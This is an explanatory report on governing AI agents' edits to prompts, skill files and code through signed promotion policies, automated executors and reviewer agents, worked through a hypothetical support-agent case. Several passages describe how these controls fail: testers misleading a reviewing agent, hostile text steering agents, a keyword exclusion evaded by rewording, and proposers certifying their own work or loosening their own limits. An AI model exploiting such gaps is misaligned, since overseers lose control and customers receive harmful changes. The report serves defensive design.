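# Delegated promotion of changes made by AI agents

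## What is delegated promotion?

Delegated promotion is a way of deciding which changes made by AI agents take effect in a working system. A person with authority over the system signs a policy that sets out which changes may take effect without individual review. The signer therefore authorises changes before they are made, and may never read them. A separate piece of software compares each change with the policy, accepts the ones that fit and sends the rest to a person.

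An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Agents write code and revise the text and settings that steer other agents, such as prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before it starts work. The practical reason to delegate any of the decisions is that agents can do this work faster than people can read the results. The word "promotion" comes from software deployment, where engineers promote a version by moving it from a test environment to the live one.

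### A running case

Maya, a hypothetical team lead, runs a customer-support agent that handles 50,000 conversations a day. The agent follows a prompt and a set of skill files, which are written procedures for particular jobs, such as dealing with a late delivery. Other agents check finished conversations for the support agent's mistakes and propose edits to the prompt and skill files. Maya has to decide how those edits take effect.

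*SelfEvoSkill* (2026) describes a skill as a package of procedural instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. Its example of a bad skill is a file that instructs a coding agent to put its changes straight into the main version of a project whose owners require a separate branch and a review. An agent that follows such a file can repeat the mistake in task after task. Maya faces the same problem, because one wrong line in the late-delivery file can mean a wrong answer to every customer whose parcel is late until somebody removes it.

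Systems close to Maya's already exist. *SkillForge* (2026) describes customer-service agents in cloud technical support, where two other agents, a Diagnostician and an Optimizer, manage revisions to skill files. Human support engineers still see every reply before the customer does. Maya's agent writes to customers directly, so the effects of a bad edit reach them without human review.

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The system drafts corrections to the documentation the assistant uses to answer questions, screens the drafts, and prepares those that pass for human approval. No correction had yet been approved when the paper was published, so it provides evidence about the system's design but not yet about its daily use.

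### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or body with authority over the system, who may delegate part of it | Maya, who is in charge of the support agent |
| Proposer | The agent that produces a candidate change | An agent that reads finished conversations and drafts an edit |
| Proposal | A candidate change, fixed to one exact revision, that has no effect until its acceptance | An edit removing a needless second request for the order number from the late-delivery file |
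| Promotion | The act that makes a proposal part of the working system | The edited file replaces the old one, and the support agent starts using it |
| Promotion policy | A signed statement of which proposals may go in without individual review, within what limits and until when | A document in which Maya permits certain edits to skill files |
| Executor | The software that checks a proposal against the promotion policy and promotes it or passes it on | A service that publishes the edit or puts it in a team member's queue |
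| Promoter of record | The person whom the record names as having authorised a promotion | Maya, in the log entry for an edit she never read |

A proposal must be tied to one exact revision because a check applies only to the text that was checked. If the proposer could change the edit after it passed the executor's check, the support agent could receive unchecked wording.

Delegated promotion also depends on the agent that proposes a change having no control over the approval policy, the executor, the logs or the tests, since it would otherwise be certifying its own work. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions an agent may take and record those decisions in a delegation policy that the agent follows but does not write.

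Access permissions can enforce much of this. At Argonne, the account that files proposed corrections cannot merge them. Kargo, a tool for moving software versions from one environment (a "stage") to the next, lets only a project's administrator switch on automatic promotion. Kargo's *Working with Stages* explains that if the switch were in each stage's settings, a user who could edit those settings but had no right to promote could turn it on and get a version promoted anyway.

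### Four ways to decide on a change

An organisation can have a person approve each change after it is proposed and before it takes effect. The person can then read the change itself and any evidence that comes with it. In SOMA, a system that turns patterns in agents' logs into rules for all the agents, a reviewer sees a confidence score, the chain of evidence and the underlying logs before promoting or rejecting a rule. The developers argue in SOMA's *Promotion Pipeline* that the software lacks business context. For example, repeated attempts that look wasteful in the logs may be essential in financial transactions. In their worked example, a reviewer rejects a cap on the size of data requests because it would break a batch import. In *EvoAgent*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) make the user the reviewer. Their foreign-trade assistant reviews its finished sessions and drafts new or revised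 skills, and in the released version a skill changes only once the user confirms.

A language model can instead judge the change at the same moment, using only the proposal and the context that the system supplies. Somebody chose the model and wrote its instructions, but no person decides on the particular change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer. It sorts the contents of a code change into safe kinds, such as the removal of dead code, and risk signals, such as a security weakness. It accepts the change only if it detects no risk signal and its confidence score is at least 8 out of 10. The confidence score deserves some suspicion. Jiang and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, call models' self-reported confidence an unreliable indicator of correctness and note that model judges have systematic biases, including a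 preference for their own output.

Under delegated promotion, the signer decides about a whole class of changes before any of them exists. The signer knows what kinds of edit the policy covers, which parts of the system they touch and perhaps how similar edits have turned out, but not the wording of any particular edit. When a proposal arrives, the executor only checks whether the policy covers it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the permitted region a "delegation envelope" and point out that institutions already delegate authority by ratifying rules instead of every individual action.

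Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks business trips. It may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin class on its own if the fare rises by no more than a set amount, but it must refer international travel or a larger rise to a person. Formally, an action lies inside the envelope only if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority. Armesto and Kolb offer a conceptual framework and report no results from a deployed system. They also caution that an action can be fully authorised under a bad policy. This applies to Maya, because an executor will apply a policy even if it was written carelessly.

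The remaining possibility is that the agent has unrestricted write access, and its changes take effect as soon as it makes them. The only human decision is to grant that access, and whoever grants it has no information about the edits that will follow. The autopilot mode of Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, comes close to this. According to *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, autopilot mode gives the agent full autonomy in workflows that the user trusts, whereas in supervised mode a person reviews each action before it applies. Unrestricted access differs from delegated promotion, in which someone has written down the limits, software enforces them, and each acceptance carries a person's name, but the two can look alike to an outsider because no person reads the individual change in either case.

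Real systems mix these approaches. Meta's system, RADAR, puts most AI-written code changes through three layers of checks. The first is a set of fixed rules, which exclude open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law, and admit only automated changes from sources Meta has already approved. Next, a statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, and the score must be below a threshold that each organisation within Meta can set. The last layer is the language-model reviewer. Changes that fail any layer go to human review, and the rest are merged after a delay during which a person can still reject them.

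The model's verdict in RADAR is thus one condition within rules that people set in advance. Maya could similarly sign a policy that requires a favourable report from a reviewing model before any edit goes in. That would still be delegated promotion, because Maya would have decided beforehand that the report was necessary and what else had to accompany it. RADAR's settings serve much of the purpose of a promotion policy, though a signature makes it clearer who decided on them.

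AWS recommends a different mixture, with three tiers of action. Low-risk, reversible actions are "autonomous", medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator is kept aware, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a person. The label "autonomous" is a little misleading, because AWS advises customers to write the tiers as policies that software enforces before the agent can act. Someone has therefore decided in advance which actions the agent may take on its own.

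### The standard change

Authorising changes in advance is much older than AI agents. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on IT service management (running computer services for an organisation), has long had a category for such changes, called the "standard change". The *ITILV3 Glossary* (2011) defines a standard change as one that is pre-authorised, low in risk, relatively common and done according to a procedure, such as resetting a password or providing standard equipment to a new employee. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) keeps the idea and adds that the change must be well understood and fully documented.

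Continuous Delivery (2010), a website on software release practice, describes a "normal change" as one where somebody files a request for change, which reviewers assess and then authorise or reject before anyone plans or carries out the work. Staff still log a standard change, but they skip the request and use a lighter route, such as an ordinary service ticket.

This precedent carries over to Maya only in part. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university's guide for its own staff, lists the elements of a standard change: a defined trigger, authority given in advance, a risk that is usually low, and tasks that are well known, documented and proven. Maya can supply the trigger and the authority, and can keep the risk down by choosing what the policy covers. The requirement for a proven task is harder to meet. Password resets are much alike, so someone who approves the procedure once knows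 nearly everything about the thousandth reset. But each edit to a skill file is a different piece of text, so 999 harmless edits are weaker evidence about the next one than 999 harmless resets would be.

Meta draws the same line. Some of its bulk code changes come from deterministic transformations, in which a fixed program rewrites code according to a full specification, without a language model. Engineers vet the transformation once, and Meta then accepts its output without an AI review of each change. These are effectively standard changes. When a language model generates the code, the output can vary from case to case, and Adams and colleagues report that each change must pass the risk score and the AI review individually. A policy for Maya's skill files needs this stricter treatment. It can authorize changes in advance, as with a standard change, but it must also require some evidence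 about each proposal.

### Names in use

The vocabulary is not settled. People who build deployed systems mostly speak of auto-approval, auto-merge or auto-landing ("landing" is Meta's word for adding a change to the shared code), and Meta calls the lightest treatment "Blanket AutoAccept". These names describe what the software does but not who gave it permission. Kargo's "auto-promotion" is closer. An older edition of Kargo's documentation also has a setting called "promotionPolicies", but it only lists the stages in which automatic promotion is allowed, so it is much narrower than a promotion policy in the sense used here.

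Research on agents that improve themselves uses some of the same terms. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a "proposer" submits candidates, and "promotion" means that a candidate replaces the "incumbent", the version in use. *EvoSkill* (2026) includes an agent named Proposer, which studies a record of another agent's work and suggests a new skill or an edit to an existing one. *SAGE* (2026) uses the term "acceptance gate" for the step at which a system accepts or rejects an edit.

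In this report, "principal" always means a person or a body of people. Some writers also apply the word to software. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls every link in a chain of delegation a principal, including AI agents. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that spend money, uses "human principal" for the person at the top of the chain, who signs the policy of each agent below.

"Promoter of record" is not an established term. The nearest equivalents are log entries. SOMA stores the name of the person who promoted a rule under "ratified_by", and AWS advises customers to record the reviewer's identity with every oversight decision. ITIL has the "change authority", the person or group responsible for authorising a change. In SOMA, the named person could review the proposal and its evidence before deciding, whereas Maya's name would be recorded without her having had that opportunity.

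## Why not have a person approve every change?

Maya could have a teammate approve each edit instead of putting her name to edits she has never read. Software teams have long done this through code review, in which a colleague reads a change, asks for corrections and then accepts it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) attributes the practice's success to a lucky difference in speed. A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so reviewers kept up. Reviewers have lost that advantage now that agents write code so quickly.

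### The growth in load

Reviewers and better tools used to keep review delays at Meta acceptable. Adams and colleagues report that over the last year, the lines of code per human-landed change (one merged by a person, not a bot) grew by 105.9%. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and agents account for over 80% of that rise. If both figures cover the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines to review (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting.

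Anthropic (2026) reports a steeper rise for its own code, from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure seems to describe the busiest day. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. But even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average. At 12 minutes per change, reviewing that many would take 425 people a full eight-hour day.

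Smaller companies have the same problem. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes an engineering team whose merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74. By June 2026, AI accounted for at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, directors at a range of companies began saying in early 2026 that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

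These figures all concern code. An edit to one of Maya's skill files may be only a sentence long, but the reviewer still has to work out how it will affect thousands of conversations.

### How a review queue grows

A simple queue model shows why a team that has coped for years can fall behind within weeks. The model, known as M/M/1, assumes that changes arrive at random moments, that review times vary randomly around an average, and that reviewers take one change at a time in order of arrival. If reviewers can clear μ changes a day and λ arrive, the average time from a change's arrival to the decision on it is

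T = 1 / (μ − λ) days, as long as λ is smaller than μ.

Suppose a team can clear 40 changes a day, which is one every 12 minutes over eight hours.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 day (48 minutes) | 3 |
| 38 | 0.5 day (4 hours) | 19 |
| 39.5 | 2 days | 79 |
| 40 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

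Raising arrivals from 30 to 38 changes a day makes the average time to get through review five times as long, and raising them to 39.5 makes it four times as long again. Close to full capacity, reviewers have almost no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy morning. At 60 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about 20 changes daily. After 20 working days, it reaches about 400 changes, which would take the reviewers ten days to clear even if the agents submitted nothing more.

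If a promotion policy takes half of those 60 changes out of the queue, 30 remain and the average falls back to 0.1 day. Taking out only a third would leave 40, and the queue would still have no stable length.

This calculation overstates the benefit of delegation, because the changes that a policy can safely cover tend to be the ones people review quickly. Suppose 30 of the 60 changes take 6 minutes each and the other 30 take 18 minutes, so the average is still 12. If the policy covers the quick ones, the slow ones still need 540 minutes of review in a 480-minute day, and the backlog keeps growing. Whether delegation will clear a team's queue therefore depends on how much review time it saves rather than how many changes it covers.

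The organisation can shorten the queue in other ways. It can hire more reviewers, but it would have to keep hiring as fast as its agents speed up. It can also slow the agents down, which *the final bottleneck* (2026) describes as throttling the inflow until people can handle it. That is a reasonable choice where a bad change could do great harm. For Maya, it would leave known mistakes in the skill files for longer, and customers would get wrong answers in the meantime. Reviewers can also spend less time on each change, which is probably what happens when nobody decides what to do about the queue.

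### Approval fatigue

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when a system asks for approval so often that people click "approve" by reflex. It proposes rules that automatically block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so that a person decides only on the rest.

By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It has to stop and ask before doing anything else, such as making most network connections. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these interruptions drive some users to switch to a mode with no restrictions. Other users write standing permissions that are far too broad. A sizable minority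 of users within OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets the agent run almost any program written in that language. Some users approve commands without fully understanding them, because they are tired or lack expertise.

Trębacz and colleagues do not count the careless approvals, so we don't know how common they are. The other two reactions are arguably worse, because they remove the person from the decision entirely. Requiring a person to approve every change can therefore leave a system with less oversight than requiring approval only occasionally. It also makes the records misleading, because a reflexive approval and a careful one produce the same log entry.

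### Letting a second agent decide

OpenAI addressed this problem with Auto-review, released in April 2026. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides instead of the user. The requests are for single actions, not lasting changes to a system, but here too there are more of them than a person can sensibly consider.

The reviewing agent receives a condensed transcript of the session and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information without altering anything, and it returns a decision with a rationale. After a refusal, the first agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user. The software stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits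 do not change.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

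Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, while Auto-review did so for three. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review. The reviewing agent approved about 99% of the requests it reviewed.

An approval rate of 99% is no evidence of good judgement, since a reviewer that approved everything would reach 100%. OpenAI therefore also tested the reviewing agent on dangerous requests, many of them synthetic. It refused 90.3% of requests where an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of requests where hostile text had led the agent to run an attacker's code or send data out. The second figure drops to 90.2% when deletions and tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not very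 serious. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the same requests a person would have refused, which is needed to choose between a human reviewer and an agent. A tired person who sees seven bad requests in 720 may well refuse fewer than 90% of them.

In the same snapshot, nearly 93% of the actions never reached a reviewer of any kind, because someone had already decided what the agent could do inside the sandbox. If too many mundane requests go to review, OpenAI advises customers to adjust those limits first rather than train the reviewer to keep approving the requests.

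### A model's judgement and a signed rule

Auto-review also follows a written policy, which a company can replace with its own. But a model has to interpret that policy for each request, and the kind of signed rule an executor applies leaves much less to interpret. Codex supports exact rules too. For example, a user can permit commands that begin with "cargo test", which runs the tests of a program written in Rust. The software matches the words the same way every time, so the user can predict which commands the rule will allow.

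Unlike such a rule, the model can recognise that a risky-looking command is exactly what the user asked for, or that a harmless-looking one would send a password to a stranger. Trębacz and colleagues say that, compared with traditional security systems, Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". They do not expect this class of system to offer firm guarantees, and their testers could sometimes mislead the reviewing agent into approving a command.

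Maya would face the same trade-off. Suppose she signs a rule allowing any edit that only deletes a single sentence from the late-delivery file. The rule would allow the removal of the needless second request for the order number, but also of a sentence telling the agent to confirm who the customer is before giving out an address. A reviewing model would probably distinguish the two, but Maya could not say in advance which deletions it would accept. She can foresee what the rule will accept and can be blamed if she made it too broad. This favours the arrangement in Meta's RADAR, where the model can reject a change that the rules allow but cannot accept one that they exclude.

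### What individual review adds

Review has purposes besides catching faults. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), an account of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, describes a second purpose, building a shared understanding of the code. People learn how a system fits together by reading each other's changes. Adams and colleagues add that engineers at Meta use review to coordinate their work, and that people keep to higher standards when they expect a colleague to look at their changes.

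*The final bottleneck* argues that if machines cannot be accountable, people need to be able to understand what machines produce. On that view, a team that stops reading changes will eventually be responsible for a system it does not understand. This has partly happened already. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, roughly 90% of which Claude now writes.

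The argument that review builds understanding is weak for routine changes. A reviewer learns something from the first edit that removes a repeated question, but very little from the fiftieth. Human authors have an incentive to write carefully for a colleague, but agents have no obvious equivalent. Trellis (2026), an organisation that measured its own engineers' use of AI, found an average of only 0.84 comments per reviewed change, down from 0.89, a negligible difference. Comments are a crude measure, since reviewers can learn without commenting, but the low average suggests that many reviews produce no comments. At Meta, an analysis of how knowledge spreads through review found that automation currently does little to reduce that spread, because the changes RADAR accepts differ in kind from those people usually review. Adams and colleagues warn that this may not last as automation takes in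 more kinds of change.

The other argument for individual review is that a person can catch what no rule foresaw, as SOMA's reviewer did in rejecting a size cap that would have broken a batch import. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a rule also decides which changes count as routine. The deletion of the identity check is one sentence long and looks like any other tidying, but an attentive reader would stop it. The Claude Code team tries to save reviewers' attention for such cases. A classifier assigns each change zero, one or two human reviewers, and some parts of the code always require human review. Between June and September 2026, the team's merged changes more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Other parts of its process also changed, so the improvement does not prove that less human reading was harmless, but it is evidence against the view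 that quality must collapse without it.

Reviewing routine changes individually is worthwhile when the reviewer really reads them, but a long queue makes that unlikely. The loss from delegating approval is easier to see over many edits than in any one. After several hundred accepted edits, each trivial, nobody on Maya's team may know what instructions the late-delivery file now contains. Someone could restore that knowledge by reading the whole file once a month, which would take far less time than reading every edit. However, that person would find a harmful edit only after customers had received the wrong answers.

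## What does the signed policy say, and how does the executor apply it?

Maya decides to delegate the promotion of routine edits. Software has to apply her policy without further explanation from her, so she writes it as nine fields.

| Field | Maya's policy |
|---|---|
| Signer | Maya, as the person in charge of the support agent |
| Executor | One publishing service, identified by its own cryptographic key |
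| Scope | Edits to the support agent's prompt and skill files |
| Exclusions | Refund rules, tool permissions, the test set, the executor and the policy itself |
| Cap per change | At most 2% of conversations in the change's first 24 hours |
| Total cap | At most 5% of conversations for all changes on trial together, and 10 promotions a week |
| Fitness floor | A paired test on 400 held-out cases with p below 0.01, and at most 1% of solved cases broken |
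| Expiry | 28 days after signing |
| Suspension | Two rollbacks within a week |

Held-out cases are past conversations that the proposing agents have never seen. In a paired test, the old and new versions of the files handle the same cases. A p below 0.01 means that, if the edit made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred tests. An edit breaks a case if the old version solves it and the new one does not. A rollback restores the earlier version of a file.

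Naming the executor prevents other programs from publishing edits under Maya's authority. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a similar document, a signed "mandate" for individual agent actions that identifies the agent by its key, deployment and model version.

The scope lists what the policy allows, and anything missing from the list goes to a person. Maya defines the scope by files, not by kinds of wording. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) favours this approach for agents generally. Nobody can list every action an agent might take, but an organisation can say which resources the agent may touch. The paper's example is an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets.

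Refund rules commit the company's money, and tool permissions determine which systems the support agent can reach, so a mistake in either could do more harm than a badly worded reply. The other exclusions are there because an agent that could edit the test set, the executor or the policy could loosen the limits on its later edits. Most of these items are not prompt or skill files and would be out of scope anyway, but listing them keeps them excluded if, for example, somebody later moves the test cases into the skills folder.

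Maya can't just write "refund rules" in the policy, because software needs something it can match. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a draft specification for signed permissions, bans natural language from the scope because a phrase like "manage email" does not pick out a definite set of operations. Racioppi allows only simple conditions, such as lists and numeric ranges, so that an auditor can explain each one in a line. Maya therefore keeps the refund rules in separate files and excludes those files by name. She also excludes any edit that adds or removes a line containing "refund", "credit" or "compensation".

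At 50,000 conversations a day, each change is capped at 1,000 conversations in the first 24 hours, and all trials together are capped at 2,500 a day. At ten promotions a week for four weeks, Maya could become the promoter of record for 40 edits she has never read.

All of these are upper limits. Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a system can satisfy any specification made only of upper limits by refusing every useful task. An executor that escalated every proposal would fully comply with Maya's policy, but her team would have the same queue as before.

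### What the signature proves

Maya signs with a private key, a secret number that only she should hold. Signing software combines the key with the text to produce a signature, which anyone can check with her public key. If somebody later changes 2% to 20%, the check fails. A successful check shows who issued the text and that nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature shows only that someone with Maya's key signed the policy, and Nelson words the claim this way too. A thief with the key could issue policies in Maya's name, and they would all pass the signature check. Nelson recommends storing the key in hardware that makes it very hard to extract.

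A signature does not show that the rules are wise. If Maya typed 20% by mistake, the policy would still verify. Racioppi says that a mandate "bounds authority, not competence". *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another draft specification, adds that a signed permission does not show that a human reviewed the actions taken under it. Gopinath notes that even a formal certificate, which rests on mathematical proof, covers only the properties somebody wrote into the specification, and that people and institutions still have to choose the right bounds.

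Nelson calls one form of the problem a "semantic gap." For example, a user who lets an agent write to a calendar may not have meant to let it delete every event. Maya's policy has such a gap because its scope covers the identity-check sentence in the late-delivery file and no exclusion protects it. If none of the 400 test cases involves an impostor, deleting the sentence could look like an improvement, because honest customers would get their answers sooner. The executor would then promote the edit under a valid signature with every rule satisfied. Maya has to anticipate this gap before she can close it by excluding the sentence or adding impostors to the test set.

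Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that authority that was valid when granted may have lapsed by the time an agent uses it. If Maya moves to another team on the tenth day, her signature will still verify. Nelson's draft offers an optional check, in which the software compares a fingerprint of the signer's roles and permissions in the signed document with the current ones. By default, if the two don't match, the software requests a new signature but still lets the action go ahead. A stricter setting blocks the action. Maya's company needs the strict setting because otherwise edits would keep going live under the name of someone no longer in charge.

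### The executor's algorithm

When a proposal arrives, the executor works through seven steps:

1. **Verify the signature and the signer's authority.** Check the policy against Maya's public key, and check the staff directory to confirm that she still runs the support agent.
2. **Check that the policy is in force.** Stop if it has expired or if Maya has revoked it, or if two rollbacks have suspended it.
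3. **Fix the exact revision.** Copy the proposed files, compute a fingerprint of them and use only that copy from here on.
4. **Check scope, caps and evidence.** Compare the edit with the scope and exclusions, compare its planned reach with the caps, and compare the test report with the fitness floor.
5. **Reserve budget.** Set aside one of the week's ten promotions and the share of conversations that the trial will use.
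6. **Promote.** Confirm that the policy is still in force, then publish the copy from step 3.
7. **Record.** Log the policy version, the fingerprint, the test report, the result of each check and Maya's name as promoter of record.

If any step fails, the executor stops and escalates the proposal with the reason. It logs these refusals too. Nelson requires this because an unusual run of refusals can be the first sign that hostile text is steering an agent.

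The executor must hold Maya's public key before step 1. Schrock forbids software from trusting a key just because it came with the document. Otherwise anyone could write a policy, sign it, and get the executor to accept it by enclosing the matching key.

The order of the checks in steps 1, 2 and 4 doesn't affect which proposals get through, because a proposal has to pass them all. Nelson, for instance, puts revocation before the signature. But the executor has to pin the revision before checking it, and reserve budget before promoting it.

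No language model takes part in these steps, though one may have written the edit or contributed to the evidence. Racioppi makes the same choice for *Mandato*, so that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. The checks also take far less time than running 400 test conversations. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that the core of a comparable rule engine reaches each decision in under ten microseconds.

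Step 6 checks for revocation again in case Maya has withdrawn the policy while the executor was working. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) notes that revocation stops further use of a permission but does not reverse a completed operation, so if Maya revokes her policy because of a bad edit, someone still has to roll that edit back.

### Evidence about the right revision

Specifying the exact revision is not enough if the evidence concerns a different one, which can happen when an agent tidies a sentence after testing an edit. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system with this kind of weakness. It signed the permissions and the request separately, and an attacker attached a different request to valid permissions. The designers fixed this by putting both under a single signature.

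Maya's test runner likewise signs one report containing the results and the fingerprint of the files it tested. The report also has to identify the version the edit would replace, because if another edit to the late-delivery file goes live between the test and the promotion, nobody has tested the two together. *Authorization Closure Graph* handles this by recording the versions behind each successful check and withholding the action if any of them changes before execution. The support agent's language model also matters, since an edit that helps one model may make its successor perform worse. Nelson's draft can tie a permission to a particular model and block the action after an update.

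*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) observes that this kind of strictness, which ties a permission to an exact state, catches every change but also rejects many harmless ones. Each time Maya's executor promotes an edit, the test runner may have to repeat its tests on other proposals for the same files. At ten promotions a week, this adds a modest amount of testing.

Converge, a library for building systems of several agents, uses the compiler to enforce part of this. Promotion turns an agent's proposal into a "Fact", a permanent record that the software can correct only by adding new ones. Reflective Labs' *Promoter Capability Boundary Trait* defines a promotion function that accepts only a value of the type `Proposal<Validated>`. Only the validation step can create such a value, so code that tries to promote an unvalidated proposal won't compile. The function also takes the validation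 report, and the library defines an error for a report that belongs to a different proposal. Validation and promotion are separate powers, so an organisation can give them to different people or programs.

This prevents programmers from forgetting to validate, which is a real risk in a large program, but it does not set a standard for validation. A programmer can leave the list of supporting evidence empty, although the promotion record has room for it and names an approver. The guarantee also covers only code that uses the library. A program with direct write access to Maya's skill files could bypass the library, so Maya would also need access permissions to protect those files.

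### Reserving budget before promotion

Suppose the policy allows ten promotions a week, nine have been used, and two proposals pass their tests at the same moment. Two copies of the executor each check the count and find one promotion left. Both promote, which brings the week's total to eleven.

Schrock's draft prevents this with a reservation. The software computes

available = total − used − reserved

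and makes the reservation in the same indivisible operation. The first copy finds 10 − 9 − 0 = 1 and takes it. The second finds 10 − 9 − 1 = 0 and escalates. This works only if both copies use the same store. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, a third draft, separates the limit, which travels inside the signed document, from the count, which the checking software keeps. A document can be presented twice, so a count inside it would be worthless. Hassan also warns that checkers with separate counts can each spend the whole limit. Two such executors could make 20 promotions a week under Maya's policy.

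Reserving budget first also helps after a crash. If the executor fails while publishing, its records may not show whether the edit went live. Under Schrock's rules, the reserved budget still counts as used. Maya's team might lose one promotion that week, which is better than exceeding a limit she signed.

### Keeping the proposer away from the evidence

Maya gives the test runner its own key to stop the proposing agents from certifying their own work, and the executor accepts only reports signed with that key. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft on approving single actions, similarly bars whoever initiates an action from approving it.

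The policy also needs to exclude less obvious kinds of self-certification. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) concerns agents that decide whether different records refer to the same person or thing. Under its promotion rules, neither an agent's confidence nor a "verified" label written by a language model is sufficient evidence, and ten unverified observations that agree are still unverified. Five agents that endorse an edit to the late-delivery file may all be relying on the same misread conversation.

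### One accepted proposal and one escalated

On the ninth day, an agent proposes an edit to the late-delivery file that removes a needless second request for the order number. The signature is valid, Maya still runs the support agent, and the policy is in force. The executor copies the file and computes its fingerprint. The edit changes one skill file and nothing that the policy excludes.

The test report has the same fingerprint. Of the 400 cases, the old version solved 300. The new version solved 14 that the old one failed, and failed 2 that the old one solved. This gives a p of about 0.004, and the two broken cases are 0.7% of 300, so the edit meets the floor. Another edit is already on trial with 2% of conversations, and the team has used three promotions this week. The executor reserves the fourth promotion and another 2% of conversations, bringing the total on trial to 4%. It then publishes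 the file to the newly reserved 2% and logs Maya as promoter of record, although nobody has read the edit.

The next day, an agent proposes adding an instruction to the same file for the support agent to offer a refund when a parcel is more than ten days late. The test results are even better, with 21 newly solved cases and one broken. But the new line contains the word "refund", so the executor stops at step 4, before reserving anything. It places the proposal in the team's queue with the test report and the exclusion that applied. *Mandato* presents escalations similarly, showing the reviewer the relevant clause beside the proposed action.

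The excellent results do not help, because no evidence can override an exclusion. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* applies the same principle to agents that change over time. Good performance can affect an agent's current authority but cannot raise the fixed ceiling on it. The principle is sensible here because customers like refunds, so an edit that offers more of them may well do better in a test that ignores their cost.

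The word list is still a weak safeguard. If the sentence had read "give the customer their money back", the executor would have promoted the change. The list will also escalate harmless edits, such as a correction to the spelling of "refund", but reviewing each one takes only a minute or two. Adding a check by a reviewing model would probably catch a refund described in other words.

### Passing authority on

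Suppose Maya wants Ben, who leads the deliveries team, to run his own policy for the delivery skill files. Ben's policy may allow less than Maya's, but never more. This is attenuation, the rule that delegated authority can only narrow when someone passes it on.

Hassan says the new policy's scope must lie within the old one's, its conditions must be at least as tight, and it must expire no later. Ben could therefore limit his policy to the delivery files, require a p below 0.005 and have it expire after a week, but he could not include refund rules, let a change reach 3% of conversations or keep his policy running after Maya's ends.

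In Hassan's example, a person asks an assistant agent to arrange a car rental and lets it read bookings, create bookings and authorise payments. The assistant passes the job to another company's booking agent, but leaves out the permission to pay. The rental service checks both steps of the delegation and will refuse a payment request. Checking only the last step would not be enough. In one of Hassan's test cases, the first party may only read bookings, the second grants a third the power to create them, and the third passes on only the power to read. The last step looks properly narrow, but the software must reject the whole chain because the middle step granted more than the first allowed.

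Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as only what every link in its chain permits, so a link that grants more than the others adds no authority. The idea comes from older work on computer security, where a program holds its permissions as unforgeable tokens and can make weaker tokens from them but not stronger ones. Tallam's closest model is the macaroon, a web credential whose added conditions can only restrict its use. The rule also applies to Maya, so if her company freezes all changes to customer systems over Christmas, her signature cannot lift the freeze.

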